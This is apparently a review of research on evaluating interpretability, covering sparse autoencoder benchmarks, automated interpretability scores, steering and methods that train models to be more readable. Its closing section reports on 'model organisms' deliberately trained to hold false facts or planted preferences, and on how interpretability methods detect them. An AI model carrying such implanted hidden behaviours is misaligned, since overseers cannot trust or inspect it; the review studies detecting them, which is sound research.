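Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tests reliability and, where possible, validity for SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs. SAE designs improve through small changes, which researchers justify by their scores on this suite. If the scores are unreliable, later work may build on changes that didn't help. The audit covers six evaluations:

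- Sparse probing selects the k features that reveal most about some property of a text, such as its language, and trains a probe on those features alone. High accuracy with a small k means that the SAE concentrates the concept in a few features. This evaluation uses five data sets.
- Sae-probes is a variant of sparse probing with 113 data sets and more careful tuning of each probe.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one that learned to recognise doctors from data in which every doctor is a man. The evaluator switches off the N features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
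- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one probe for each of several professions. The evaluator switches off the N features that matter most to one probe and measures how much more accuracy it loses than the others.
- The automated interpretability score covers 1,000 randomly chosen features.
- RAVEL tests whether an evaluator can use an SAE's features to change one fact that a model gives about something, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language.

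By Chanin's criteria, a good metric tracks an SAE's true quality wherever that quality can be computed. It rises as the SAE trains and gives the same SAE the same score every time. The scores of different SAEs differ by more than the metric's own fluctuations, and their ranking stays the same when a setting that shouldn't matter, such as N, changes.

Chanin first ran every evaluation five times on one SAE, which has about 65,000 features and reconstructs activations of Gemma-2-2B. Only the random seed changed between runs, so any spread in the scores was noise. In the main results, the standard deviation ranged from 0.2% of the average score, for sae-probes, to 23%, for TPP with N = 50. In the full results, it was 39% for TPP with N = 10.

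When two SAEs are compared using one run of each, their scores must differ by about 3.93 standard deviations of the noise to show a real difference at 95% confidence, given that the noise is estimated from only five runs. That gap is 0.008 for sae-probes with k = 5. For TPP with N = 50 it is 0.083, nearly as large as the SAE's score of 0.094.

Chanin trained four very different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them repeatedly during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, the automated interpretability score and RAVEL's disentanglement score all improved. But with N = 500, SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs, as if training had made the SAEs worse. SCR still fell for two of the four at its standard setting of N = 10.

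The metrics also differed in how clearly they separated these SAEs. The differences between SAEs were about 14 times the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next for reconstruction error, five to seven times for sae-probes, and only 1.8 times for the automated interpretability score.

Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike. Chanin therefore trained four versions of one design that differed in a single setting, using three seeds for each, and split the variance of every score into three parts. The part of interest is

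share due to the setting = V(setting) / (V(setting) + V(seed) + V(checkpoint))

where each V is the variance from that source. In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials. Of the 34 scores in the comparison, only seven exceeded it. Four of them were basic measures such as reconstruction error, which researchers had before SAEBench. The other three were sae-probes with k = 1, sae-probes with k = 5, and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

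For ordinary sparse probing with k = 1, the setting accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%. The evaluation adds little noise on a fixed SAE, so most of the seed variance probably comes from retraining, which changes many of an SAE's features.

For nine of the 34 scores, the best version was different with each seed. Chanin notes that this would happen 38% of the time if the best version were chosen at random, so this count is weaker evidence than the variance shares.

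Metrics also agreed less when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 across the four dissimilar SAEs and 0.08 across the four similar ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Sparse probing with k = 1 even tended to reverse the order given by sparse probing with k = 10. These figures are rough because each comes from rankings of only four SAEs.

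The problem of comparing similar models is worse during training, because each step compares a model with slightly altered versions of itself. Noise alone needn't ruin the result, since independent errors tend to average out over many steps. But a metric that falls as quality rises would push the model in the wrong direction throughout training.

### SAEs with known answers

SCR and TPP scores fell during training, which could mean that the metrics are bad or that the SAEs got worse. Training optimizes SAEs for reconstruction and sparsity, and the pressure for sparsity can damage features, as it does in feature absorption. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need SAEs whose true quality they can compute.

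SynthSAEBench-16k, which Chanin built with a colleague, generates each artificial activation by adding a few of 16,384 known directions. Many directions form hierarchies, in which a direction can be active only if its parent is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and measured their true quality in two ways. One is the average cosine similarity between an SAE's directions and the best-matching true directions. The other is how accurately each SAE feature detects when the corresponding true feature is active. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either measure.

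The table summarizes the tests for some of the metrics. The last column gives each metric's rank correlation with the first measure of true quality. For sparse probing, this correlation is based on tasks about single directions.

| Metric | Noise on one SAE | During training | Variance due to the setting | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.2% | rises | 25% | not tested |
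| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 1.2% | rises | 5% | 0.70 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.2% | rises | 25% | not testable |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.5% | rises | 16% | not testable |
| SCR, N = 10 | 4.4% | falls for two of four SAEs | 9% | 0.65 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 6.2% | falls | 5% | −0.64 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 39% | rises | 10% | −0.03 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 2.8% | falls | 5% | 0.60 |

Sparse probing tracked true quality fairly well, but its score can level off while an SAE still has a lot of room to improve. With k = 16, its accuracy on single directions was above 99% for almost every trained SAE, while the SAEs' average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

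With N = 500, better SAEs got lower SCR scores. This supports Chanin's view that the fall in scores during training is a fault of the metric. Even with N = 10, a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The correlation between SCR and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often the artificial directions were active or how much their strength varied, though each variant had only five trained SAEs.

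The evidence against TPP is more mixed. At its standard setting of N = 10, TPP had no correlation with the first measure of quality. At N = 500, where TPP fell during training, the correlation was 0.60. But the correlation was higher, at 0.71, when the task concerned directions that the SAEs were too small to include. TPP therefore seems to depend on something other than how well an SAE captures the concepts in the test.

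The automated interpretability score and RAVEL can't be tested this way. The automated interpretability score needs features that respond to something in a text, and the artificial directions have no meaning for a language model to describe. RAVEL needs a real language model whose answers change when someone edits its activations. Both evaluations did fairly well on the other tests, but those tests measure reliability, and an arbitrary but repeatable function of the features could also pass them.

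The artificial data are also based on the assumption that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. If real models store information differently, a metric could pass this test and still give wrong results on them. Chanin accepts that even the metrics that passed every check may be inaccurate for language models.

In a further experiment, Chanin shuffled the directions that a Gemma-2-2B SAE uses to reconstruct activations, so that every feature was active on the same texts as before but contributed the wrong direction. The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, and the scores for both kinds of sparse probing did not change noticeably. But RAVEL's disentanglement score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero. An SAE trained only to score well on probing or automated interpretability could therefore have useless reconstruction directions.

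Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, and to improve other existing metrics the way sae-probes improved sparse probing, by using more data sets and tuning the probes better. The repeated runs and the comparison of similar SAEs both support this approach. The synthetic tests support it only indirectly, because they used 92 artificial tasks instead of the 113 data sets in sae-probes.

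### What automated interpretability scores leave out

An automated interpretability score that measures what a model has learned should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on copies with random weights. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 then described 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, they gave Llama passages with some words marked and asked it to use the description to identify the passages where the marked words activate the feature.

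For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The difference was clearer for small models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers found that such scores distinguished trained models from random ones well. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the scores are similar "in many settings".

Another control gave the trained model fresh random numbers for every occurrence of a word. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the scoring method does respond to some differences. In a random network, a given word still enters as the same numbers each time, and an SAE can find features that respond to that word. "Active on the word 'river'" may then be an accurate description. A high score is evidence that the description predicts the feature's activity, but not that the model learned anything of interest in training.

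Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely score a random model for comparison, to correct how they interpret the old metric. They also test a new metric, the entropy of a feature's activity across different words. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models and tended to be lower in random ones, which suggests that the trained models had more abstract features. But it was also consistently high in the control with random inputs, so high entropy can come from disorder as well as abstraction. A designer who rewarded it could get features that respond to unrelated words. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and the main evidence for the metric is that it separated these particular groups of models.

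An accurate description may fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) counts how often features share a description, using 722 features of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier project. The experts used only 235 different descriptions, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone described 101 features. Picking out one feature among 722 takes 9.5 bits of information, and a description supplied 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features.

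These figures may not be typical. The experts labelled many features in the same conceptual area, which makes repeated descriptions more likely. More than half of the repeated descriptions occurred in more than one layer, so adding the layer to the label would resolve some collisions. McCann gives 470 features for one model and 277 for the other. These total 747, not 722, and the one duplicate he mentions doesn't explain the difference. He expects more collisions among descriptions written by language models, but hasn't measured them.

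The usual score can't detect the problem because it is calculated for each feature separately. McCann proves that two features with the same description get the same score if they are active on exactly the same test texts. This proof covers an extreme case, in which no description of when a feature is active could distinguish the two. A more practical weakness is the choice of test texts. Suppose one feature responds to European rivers and another to African rivers. If the test mixes passages that activate a feature with random ones, the description "names of rivers" scores well for both features, because random passages rarely mention rivers. The score drops only if the test includes rivers that don't activate the feature.

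McCann proposes a repair and a new metric. The repair divides the old score by the number of features with the same description, which is 101 for "plural nouns". It takes almost no compute, but an explainer could avoid the penalty by adding a different irrelevant word to each description.

The new metric, discrimination scoring, compares each feature with its nearest neighbours, the features active on the most similar texts. A language model reads the feature's description and two texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only the neighbour. The score is how often the model rates the first text as more likely to activate the feature. In the example above, "Names of rivers" would score about 0.5, no better than guessing, while "European rivers" would score close to 1. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the new metric takes roughly 32 times as much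 compute as the old score. McCann hasn't tested either proposal, and the new metric also depends on a language model as judge.

A feature may also fail to respond to texts that fit its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) measure how reliably a feature responds to texts like the ones that activate it. For each feature, they collect 15 texts that activate it and have a language model write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. The language model never sees a description of the feature, so a bad description can't distort the result.

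The test used an SAE with about a million features on Gemma-2-2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 were usable because they were active often enough and stayed active on shortened texts. Sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with the automated interpretability score. Among 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. If a feature for harmful requests is one of these, an engineer who monitors it will miss most harmful requests.

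When a new text fails to activate a feature, the text may be a poor imitation of the feature's real examples. Tian and colleagues checked this by having human annotators compare texts with the real examples without knowing where each text came from. The annotators rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated to the examples. Most new metrics have less support than this, but the study was small and covered only features with high interpretability scores, and one author helped with the annotation.

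Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger SAEs have higher automated interpretability scores, so the two metrics rank SAE sizes in opposite orders. Sensitivity can't replace automated interpretability scores, because a feature that is active on every text has perfect sensitivity but reveals nothing about what a text contains.

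### Interpretability scores and steering

Another way to test a metric is to see whether it predicts success at some task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, chose steering, which means changing a model's output by editing its activations. To steer towards the concept "cake", for example, they add a multiple of the cake feature's direction:

new activation = x + α · m · v

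Here x is the original activation, v the feature's direction, m a typical scale for the feature and α the steering strength. A language model gives the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1.

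Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared the SAEs' automated interpretability scores with their steering scores and found a Kendall rank coefficient of 0.298. The coefficient is 1 if the two scores rank every pair of SAEs in the same order, 0 if same and opposite orders are equally common, and −1 if every pair is in opposite orders. Excluding ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score in about 65% of pairs.

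The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54. For SAEs with about 520 features active at a time, the coefficient was −0.22, but this could be chance, since there were only 15 SAEs at each level of sparsity.

Wang and colleagues also looked for features suitable for steering. They amplified one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. Choosing the features with the largest effect improved steering scores by an average of about 53% compared with the best earlier selection method. After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero.

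Part of the gap arises because steering uses the direction that a feature adds to the activations, while the automated interpretability score depends only on when the feature is active. In Chanin's experiment, shuffling all the directions left the score unchanged, so a feature can score well even if its direction is useless for steering.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a new metric rather than repair the old one. For someone who wants to steer a model, the main thing left to check is whether the language model rates the texts as people would. But steering is another proxy for understanding. An engineer can find a useful direction by trial and error without knowing how the model uses it, and an accurate description of a feature may help a reader who doesn't intend to steer the model.

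### Weighting features by their share of the activity

Most SAE metrics give every feature equal weight. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that a few features account for much of the activity. They define the dominance of feature i on an input x as its share of the total:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

where fᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature is active. In SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten that are active most often typically make up 7.8% of the activity on an input. In some SAEs they make up more than 30%.

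Suppose one feature in an SAE accounts for 40% of the activity and has an interpretability score of 0.5, while 60 other features account for 1% each and score 0.9. The ordinary average score is 0.89, but the average weighted by dominance (each feature's share of the activity) is 0.74. Anyone who used this SAE to explain the model's activations would rely on the low-scoring feature for 40% of the explanation.

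Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found this pattern in practice. The dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the rest and more often duplicated one another. Greater sparsity may aggravate the problem. For 17 of 18 combinations of size and design, sparser SAEs on GPT-2 tended to have higher dominance. Zhang and Wang suggest that the sparsity penalty may partly suppress minor features and concentrate activity in a few large ones, rather than always splitting activations into finer concepts. A designer who used sparsity as a metric would count this concentration as an improvement.

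Zhang and Wang's metric, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), takes dominance into account when judging whether features stand for single concepts. It corrects the automated interpretability score while keeping the same basic procedure. They also criticise tests that only ask whether a feature is active on randomly chosen text. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no example, in which case the test can't show whether the feature's description is right.

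They also want to state what all these metrics are for. In their view, an SAE should provide a set of basic units for explaining a model, with one feature for each concept and one concept for each feature. From this they derive five requirements:

1. No two features duplicate each other.
2. The features cover all the relevant concepts.
3. Each feature stands for one concept.
4. Every feature is active on some inputs.
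5. Only a few features are active on any one input, so that a person can follow the explanation.

This gives researchers a reason to prefer some metrics to others, much as Cronbach and Meehl wanted a theory behind each psychological test. But the requirements assume that some set of concepts, at some level of detail, is the right one, whereas Leask and colleagues found no natural size for an SAE's dictionary. Zhang and Wang say that researchers can check the third requirement directly only where they know the true concepts, as in synthetic data. They concede that for a real language model, the evidence depends on the chosen level of detail, the test data and the language models that write and judge the descriptions. Weighting by dominance corrects how the scores are averaged, but it doesn't by itself address Heap and colleagues' finding that features of a random network can score about as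 well as those of a trained one.

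## Experiments that train models for interpretability

The metrics in these tests score trained models or SAEs fitted to them. Other experiments change the model itself, by adding an interpretability term to its loss or by constraining its design. A gain in interpretability is more convincing if it also appears on a held-out metric. The method's practical value depends on how much it reduces performance, how much compute it adds, and whether applying more of it would still help.

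### Two early attempts

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Sparsity*, reasoned that people can follow a neural network if a small decision tree gives nearly the same answers. Their method, tree regularisation, runs the network on the training data, fits a tree to its outputs and counts how many questions the tree asks about an average input. A tree that settles 80% of patients with two questions and the rest with five has an average path length of 2.6. Training then minimises

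L(θ) + λ · Ω(θ)

where Ω(θ) is the average path length of the tree fitted to the network with parameters θ.

Like a count of connections, this penalty has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in θ usually leaves the tree as it was. Wu and colleagues replaced the penalty with a learned stand-in:

1. Save the network's parameters at many points during training.
2. For each saved version, fit a tree and record its true path length.
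3. Train a second, small network to predict the path length from the parameters.
4. Use this prediction, which has a gradient, as the penalty.
5. Repeat from time to time, because training moves the main network to parameters that the small network has never seen.

Training uses the small network's prediction of path length, which is itself a proxy for how easily a person can follow the network. If the prediction is too low for some parameters, training can move towards them without making the tree shorter. Designers can detect this by fitting a new tree and measuring its path length. They can also check how often the tree and the network agree, since the loss doesn't reward agreement. On hospital, HIV and speech data, tree-regularised networks predicted better than networks with standard penalties on weight size, when both had to match a small tree.

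*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) changed the network's design but not its loss. It replaced the function that determines each neuron's activation with one that multiplies the neuron's input by its share in a softmax, a formula that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. If four neurons each receive an input of 1, each share is a quarter and each neuron outputs 0.25. If one neuron receives 4 and the others 0, that neuron outputs 3.79. A feature spread thinly across many neurons therefore loses most of its signal, but it loses little if it is concentrated in one.

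People then inspected neurons without knowing which kind of model they came from. The share with a readily apparent meaning rose from about 35% to about 60%, with little or no loss of performance. This is a good check because the training loss contained no human judgements. But to keep performance up, Elhage and colleagues had to rescale the activations after the new function, and rescaling can amplify weak signals that are spread over many neurons. They found some evidence that the model used these signals, so that some features became easier to see while others became harder. The share of interpretable neurons doesn't reveal such a shift, because the inspectors could count only the neurons whose meaning they recognised.

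### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limit the connections between neurons. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, rather than using a penalty. The designer therefore chooses the density directly, as in the constrained methods that Ramirez and colleagues describe. The network starts dense, and the permitted number of nonzero weights usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The team also sets about three quarters of the activations to zero.

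Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. To measure the models' interpretability, they wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed loss, normally 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The search learns an on-off switch for every node (a neuron or one channel of another component) and minimises a weighted sum of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that are off stay frozen at their average activation. The metric is the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

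Circuit size is a held-out metric in the sense that it wasn't part of the model's training loss. But it is close to what training enforces, since a network with few connections has fewer to put in any circuit, and the team also used it to compare variants of the method. The best support for the metric comes from the researchers' study of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They spent about a day on each, working out what it does.

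One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. According to the researchers' analysis, it detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. That suggests two ways to fool it. A very long list should dilute the average, so that the model closes a nested list too early, and unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should raise it. Both tricks worked. The long lists fooled the circuit, the full model and dense models of similar ability. A wrong explanation could easily have failed this test, whereas counting the circuit's connections doesn't require an explanation of how it works.

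Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed led to both smaller circuits and better predictions. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger, and forcing too many activations to zero worsened the trade-off between circuit size and prediction quality. Gao and colleagues say that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

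### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories and mostly reproduced the main result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

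The replication then tests whether the circuits describe what the model does. In one task, the model has to continue a phrase about a named person with "he" or "she", which takes a circuit of about ten nodes. The researcher changed the correct answers to "is" after male names and "when" after female names. The model would not have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The larger size is some reassurance, but 30 nodes is still very few.

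In another task, the correct pronoun refers to the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences in which the two had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by finding the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model must use something like the first rule, because it gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender. Across 77 successful searches with different random seeds, many circuits had found the second rule and gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences.

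A commenter on the post who works on parameter decomposition offers the explanation that switching off many nodes changes the computation, and that a search can find a set of nodes whose removal effects cancel out in a way that meets its objective. The commenter suggests switching off random or adversarially chosen sets of the unneeded nodes, since a faithful circuit should keep working whichever of them are off.

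As the researcher acknowledges, these results are stronger evidence of a problem with the search than of a problem with sparse training. The replication also set switched-off nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their average. The researcher now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for the pronoun task would have needed about 100 more nodes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since the setting that improved the metric may have made the explanations worse. We don't yet know whether sparse models still have smaller circuits when the search must also find faithful ones.

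### A check on single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested sparse models without searching for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they delete one weight at a time and record where in a text the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the previous word is a verb of speaking". They then test each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and again only where it doesn't:

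score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the increase in loss that disappears when the deleted weight is restored only where the rule applies, and inverse is the share that disappears when it is restored only everywhere else. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.0001 too high, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.0008 too high, so inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of all positions fails automatically, which excludes rules such as "this weight always matters".

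The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts a weight only if its average score over ten further samples of text was reliably high.

| Model | Same text as the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model (short stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model (short stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
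| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Nobody had trained or selected the sparse models for this score, so it is a better held-out metric than circuit size. The short-story models differ by a factor of less than two on the text used to write the rules, but by a factor of about six on the stricter test of ten new samples. Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable short description.

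The comparison also favours sparse models for a reason unrelated to readability. Dense models spread their computation over many weights, so few individual weights have a large effect. The result therefore shows that individual weights are a poor unit for explaining dense models, but these models might still be readable in some other unit.

### Writing the concepts in from the start

The company Guide Labs trains language models to use concepts that already have names. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company labelled its training data with these concepts. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and Guide Labs grouped the roughly 500 million resulting tags into more than 33,000 concepts, such as "gradient descent" and "Mediterranean cuisine". An automatic annotator then labelled over a trillion tokens of training text. The quality check was lenient,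 since it accepted a label if the concept was at least minimally present in the passage.

Just before the output layer, a concept module rebuilds the model's internal state as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

Here k contains the labelled concepts, u contains further concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible next word is also a sum of contributions. Suppose the word "olive" scores 7, of which 4 comes from "Mediterranean cuisine", 2 from other concepts and 1 from the remainder. Removing "Mediterranean cuisine" from the sum lowers the score by exactly 4.

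The loss is L(θ) + Σ λⱼ · Pⱼ(θ), where each λⱼ weights a penalty Pⱼ. One penalty applies when the model fails to detect the labelled concepts in a passage, another when the parts fail to reconstruct the internal state, and a third when k and u store the same information. The loss also penalises a large remainder ε. Otherwise ε could account for most of the prediction, and the decomposition would be exact but uninformative.

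Each concept's contribution to the sum is exact, but its name can be misleading. For example, a concept called "sports" could also carry information about gender, a problem Guide Labs calls concept leakage. The sum also explains only the last step, from the internal state to the next word. The module has about 4% of the parameters in the company's 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, and the many layers that decide which concepts are active remain as opaque as in any other transformer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explicitly doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

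Steerling-8B's developers can also check which words of a prompt mattered by replacing a word with a blank and seeing how the output changes. The model is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in blanked-out words, so it has seen such inputs throughout its training. The metrics that Zhou and Shah studied also remove words, but a classifier may never have seen such damaged sentences in training, so its output on them may reveal little about how it processes normal ones.

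Guide Labs trained ordinary and diffusion models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of compute. The models with the module had a slightly higher loss, and the gap didn't grow with compute. But loss curves flatten as compute increases, so making up a constant gap in loss would take more and more extra compute.

All four interpretability metrics improved with compute. They measure how well the model detects labelled concepts, how separate k and u are, how much of the prediction passes through concepts, and how well the words that each concept promotes match its name and description. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) fits each of them with a curve that levels off:

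m(C) = e ± A · C^(−β)

where C is compute, e is the value that the metric approaches, and A and β are fitted constants. If β were 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute would halve the remaining distance to e. Three of the four metrics for Steerling-8B came out close to the values predicted from much smaller models, and the fourth was better than predicted.

Guide Labs found that detection and separation depend mainly on the number of parameters, while the match with human labels depends mainly on the amount of training data. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose which metric to favour, and even models trained with this one recipe can be "more interpretable" in different senses.

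Guide Labs chose the concepts, the loss and the metrics, and ran the tests. The first three metrics largely measure what the loss rewards, so their improvement mostly shows that training worked as intended. The fourth is the closest to a held-out metric, because it compares a concept's effect on the output with the meaning of its label. An outside team could run a stronger test by checking whether people who see the concepts predict Steerling-8B's answers better than people who see a misleading set of concepts.

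Guide Labs' benchmark results also don't show how much training for interpretability reduces performance. In the table that accompanies *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven tests, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, average 57.8. Guide Labs says its model is ahead of those trained with comparable compute. Among models that used about twice its compute, it beats LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but LLaDA 8B, also a diffusion model, averages 61.8.

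Steerling-8B's lead over the two older models comes entirely from the two mathematics tests, and it had extra training on mathematics and code. On the other five tests it averages 61.8, against 64.0 for LLaMA2 and 64.3 for DeepSeek. Differences in data and compute affect all these comparisons. The comparison of matched models with and without the module is better evidence of how much interpretability degrades a model, but it measures loss and not performance on tasks.

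### Changing the task loss itself

Training can also become more interpretable without a separate term. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, replace the last step of the usual loss. A standard network scores each possible answer by multiplying its final activations x with a vector of weights for that answer. Harmonic loss uses the distance between the two:

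dᵢ = ‖wᵢ − x‖ and pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / Σⱼ (1/dⱼⁿ)

where wᵢ is the weight vector for answer i, pᵢ is the answer's probability and n is a constant that the designer sets. If x is 1 unit from the right answer and 3 units from the only other one, then n = 1 gives the right answer a probability of 0.75 and n = 2 gives it 0.9.

With the standard loss, a probability of 1 would require infinitely large scores, so the weights can keep growing as long as training continues. Harmonic loss gives a probability of 1 when x equals the weight vector of the right answer. Training therefore has a finite target, and each weight vector ends up at the centre of the examples that share its answer, so people can read it as a typical case.

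Baek and colleagues tested small networks on problems whose structure is known. One was addition on a clock with 31 hours, for which a natural representation arranges the numbers in a circle. Simple networks with harmonic loss formed a flat circle in almost every run, while those with the standard loss often failed to. In a task about completing parallelograms on a grid, two dimensions captured all the variation in how the harmonic networks represented the points. The harmonic networks also needed the same amount of training data as the standard ones, or less.

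Nobody trained the networks to form circles or grids, so the shapes are a held-out check, and here the gain came with no loss of accuracy. Transformers formed circles about equally often with either loss, but the circles were cleaner with harmonic loss. Baek and colleagues also report more interpretable representations in a GPT-2 model, but this result is harder to judge because language has no known shape to compare them with.

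### A penalty that reaches zero

Some interpretability terms stop working once they have done their job. Fouladi and Rahmani (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization*, let a designer state which input features should matter more than others, and by how much. For each such pair, let d be the difference in importance that the model shows. The penalty is

max(ε − d, 0) + max(d − δ, 0)

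where ε and δ are the smallest and largest acceptable differences. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, a difference of 0.02 incurs a penalty of 0.03. A difference of 0.1 incurs none, and neither does 0.15. Inside the permitted range the gradient is zero as well, so this part of the loss no longer affects training. This is saturation in the penalty.

Such a limit helps protect against over-optimisation, because pushing a feature's importance to an extreme doesn't improve the score further. It also means that two models that both meet the requirement get the same score of zero, even if one is much easier to follow.

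Fouladi and Rahmani combine the gradients of the task loss and the penalty so that each step should improve both. They tested this on artificial data with ten features, training a linear model to respect a small teacher network's ranking of the features. The penalty was 0.0004 for a linear model trained normally and 0.0005 for one trained with their method, so interpretability didn't improve by the metric they optimised. The normally trained model already met almost all the ranking requirements, which left very little room for improvement.

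Prediction error fell from about 1,004 with normal training to 292 with the expert ranking, probably because the normally trained model had not finished training. If so, the test compares how fast the two methods learn. Fouladi and Rahmani conclude that the expert ranking helped the model avoid a poor solution, but a linear model with a squared-error loss has no poor solutions to get stuck in, because its loss surface is convex. With 1,000 training examples and ten features, it also has little room to overfit.

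### Equal behaviour, unequal interpretability

All these methods assume that training can make a model more readable without changing its behaviour. Evidence for this comes from an experiment whose training objective had no interpretability term. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have some odd behaviour, usually to test whether interpretability methods can find it. Their models treated false facts about baking cakes as true, favoured Italian food, or mentioned submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

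The researchers produced each behaviour in seven ways. They trained some models on sample conversations, others on documents that mention the behaviour, and others on pairs of better and worse answers. They used each of these three kinds of data with and without unrelated text mixed in, which gave six methods. For the seventh, they worked the behaviour into the data for a stage of the model's original training. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points. They trained 61 models from two base models with about a billion parameters each.

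The researchers then used four methods to try to uncover the behaviour from the models' activations on unrelated prompts or from differences between their activations and those of the original model. The results varied widely between models that behaved alike. One of the methods was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers also trained 96 student models to imitate the outputs of a model that already had the behaviour. In students of the 61 models, the oracle identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time on average.

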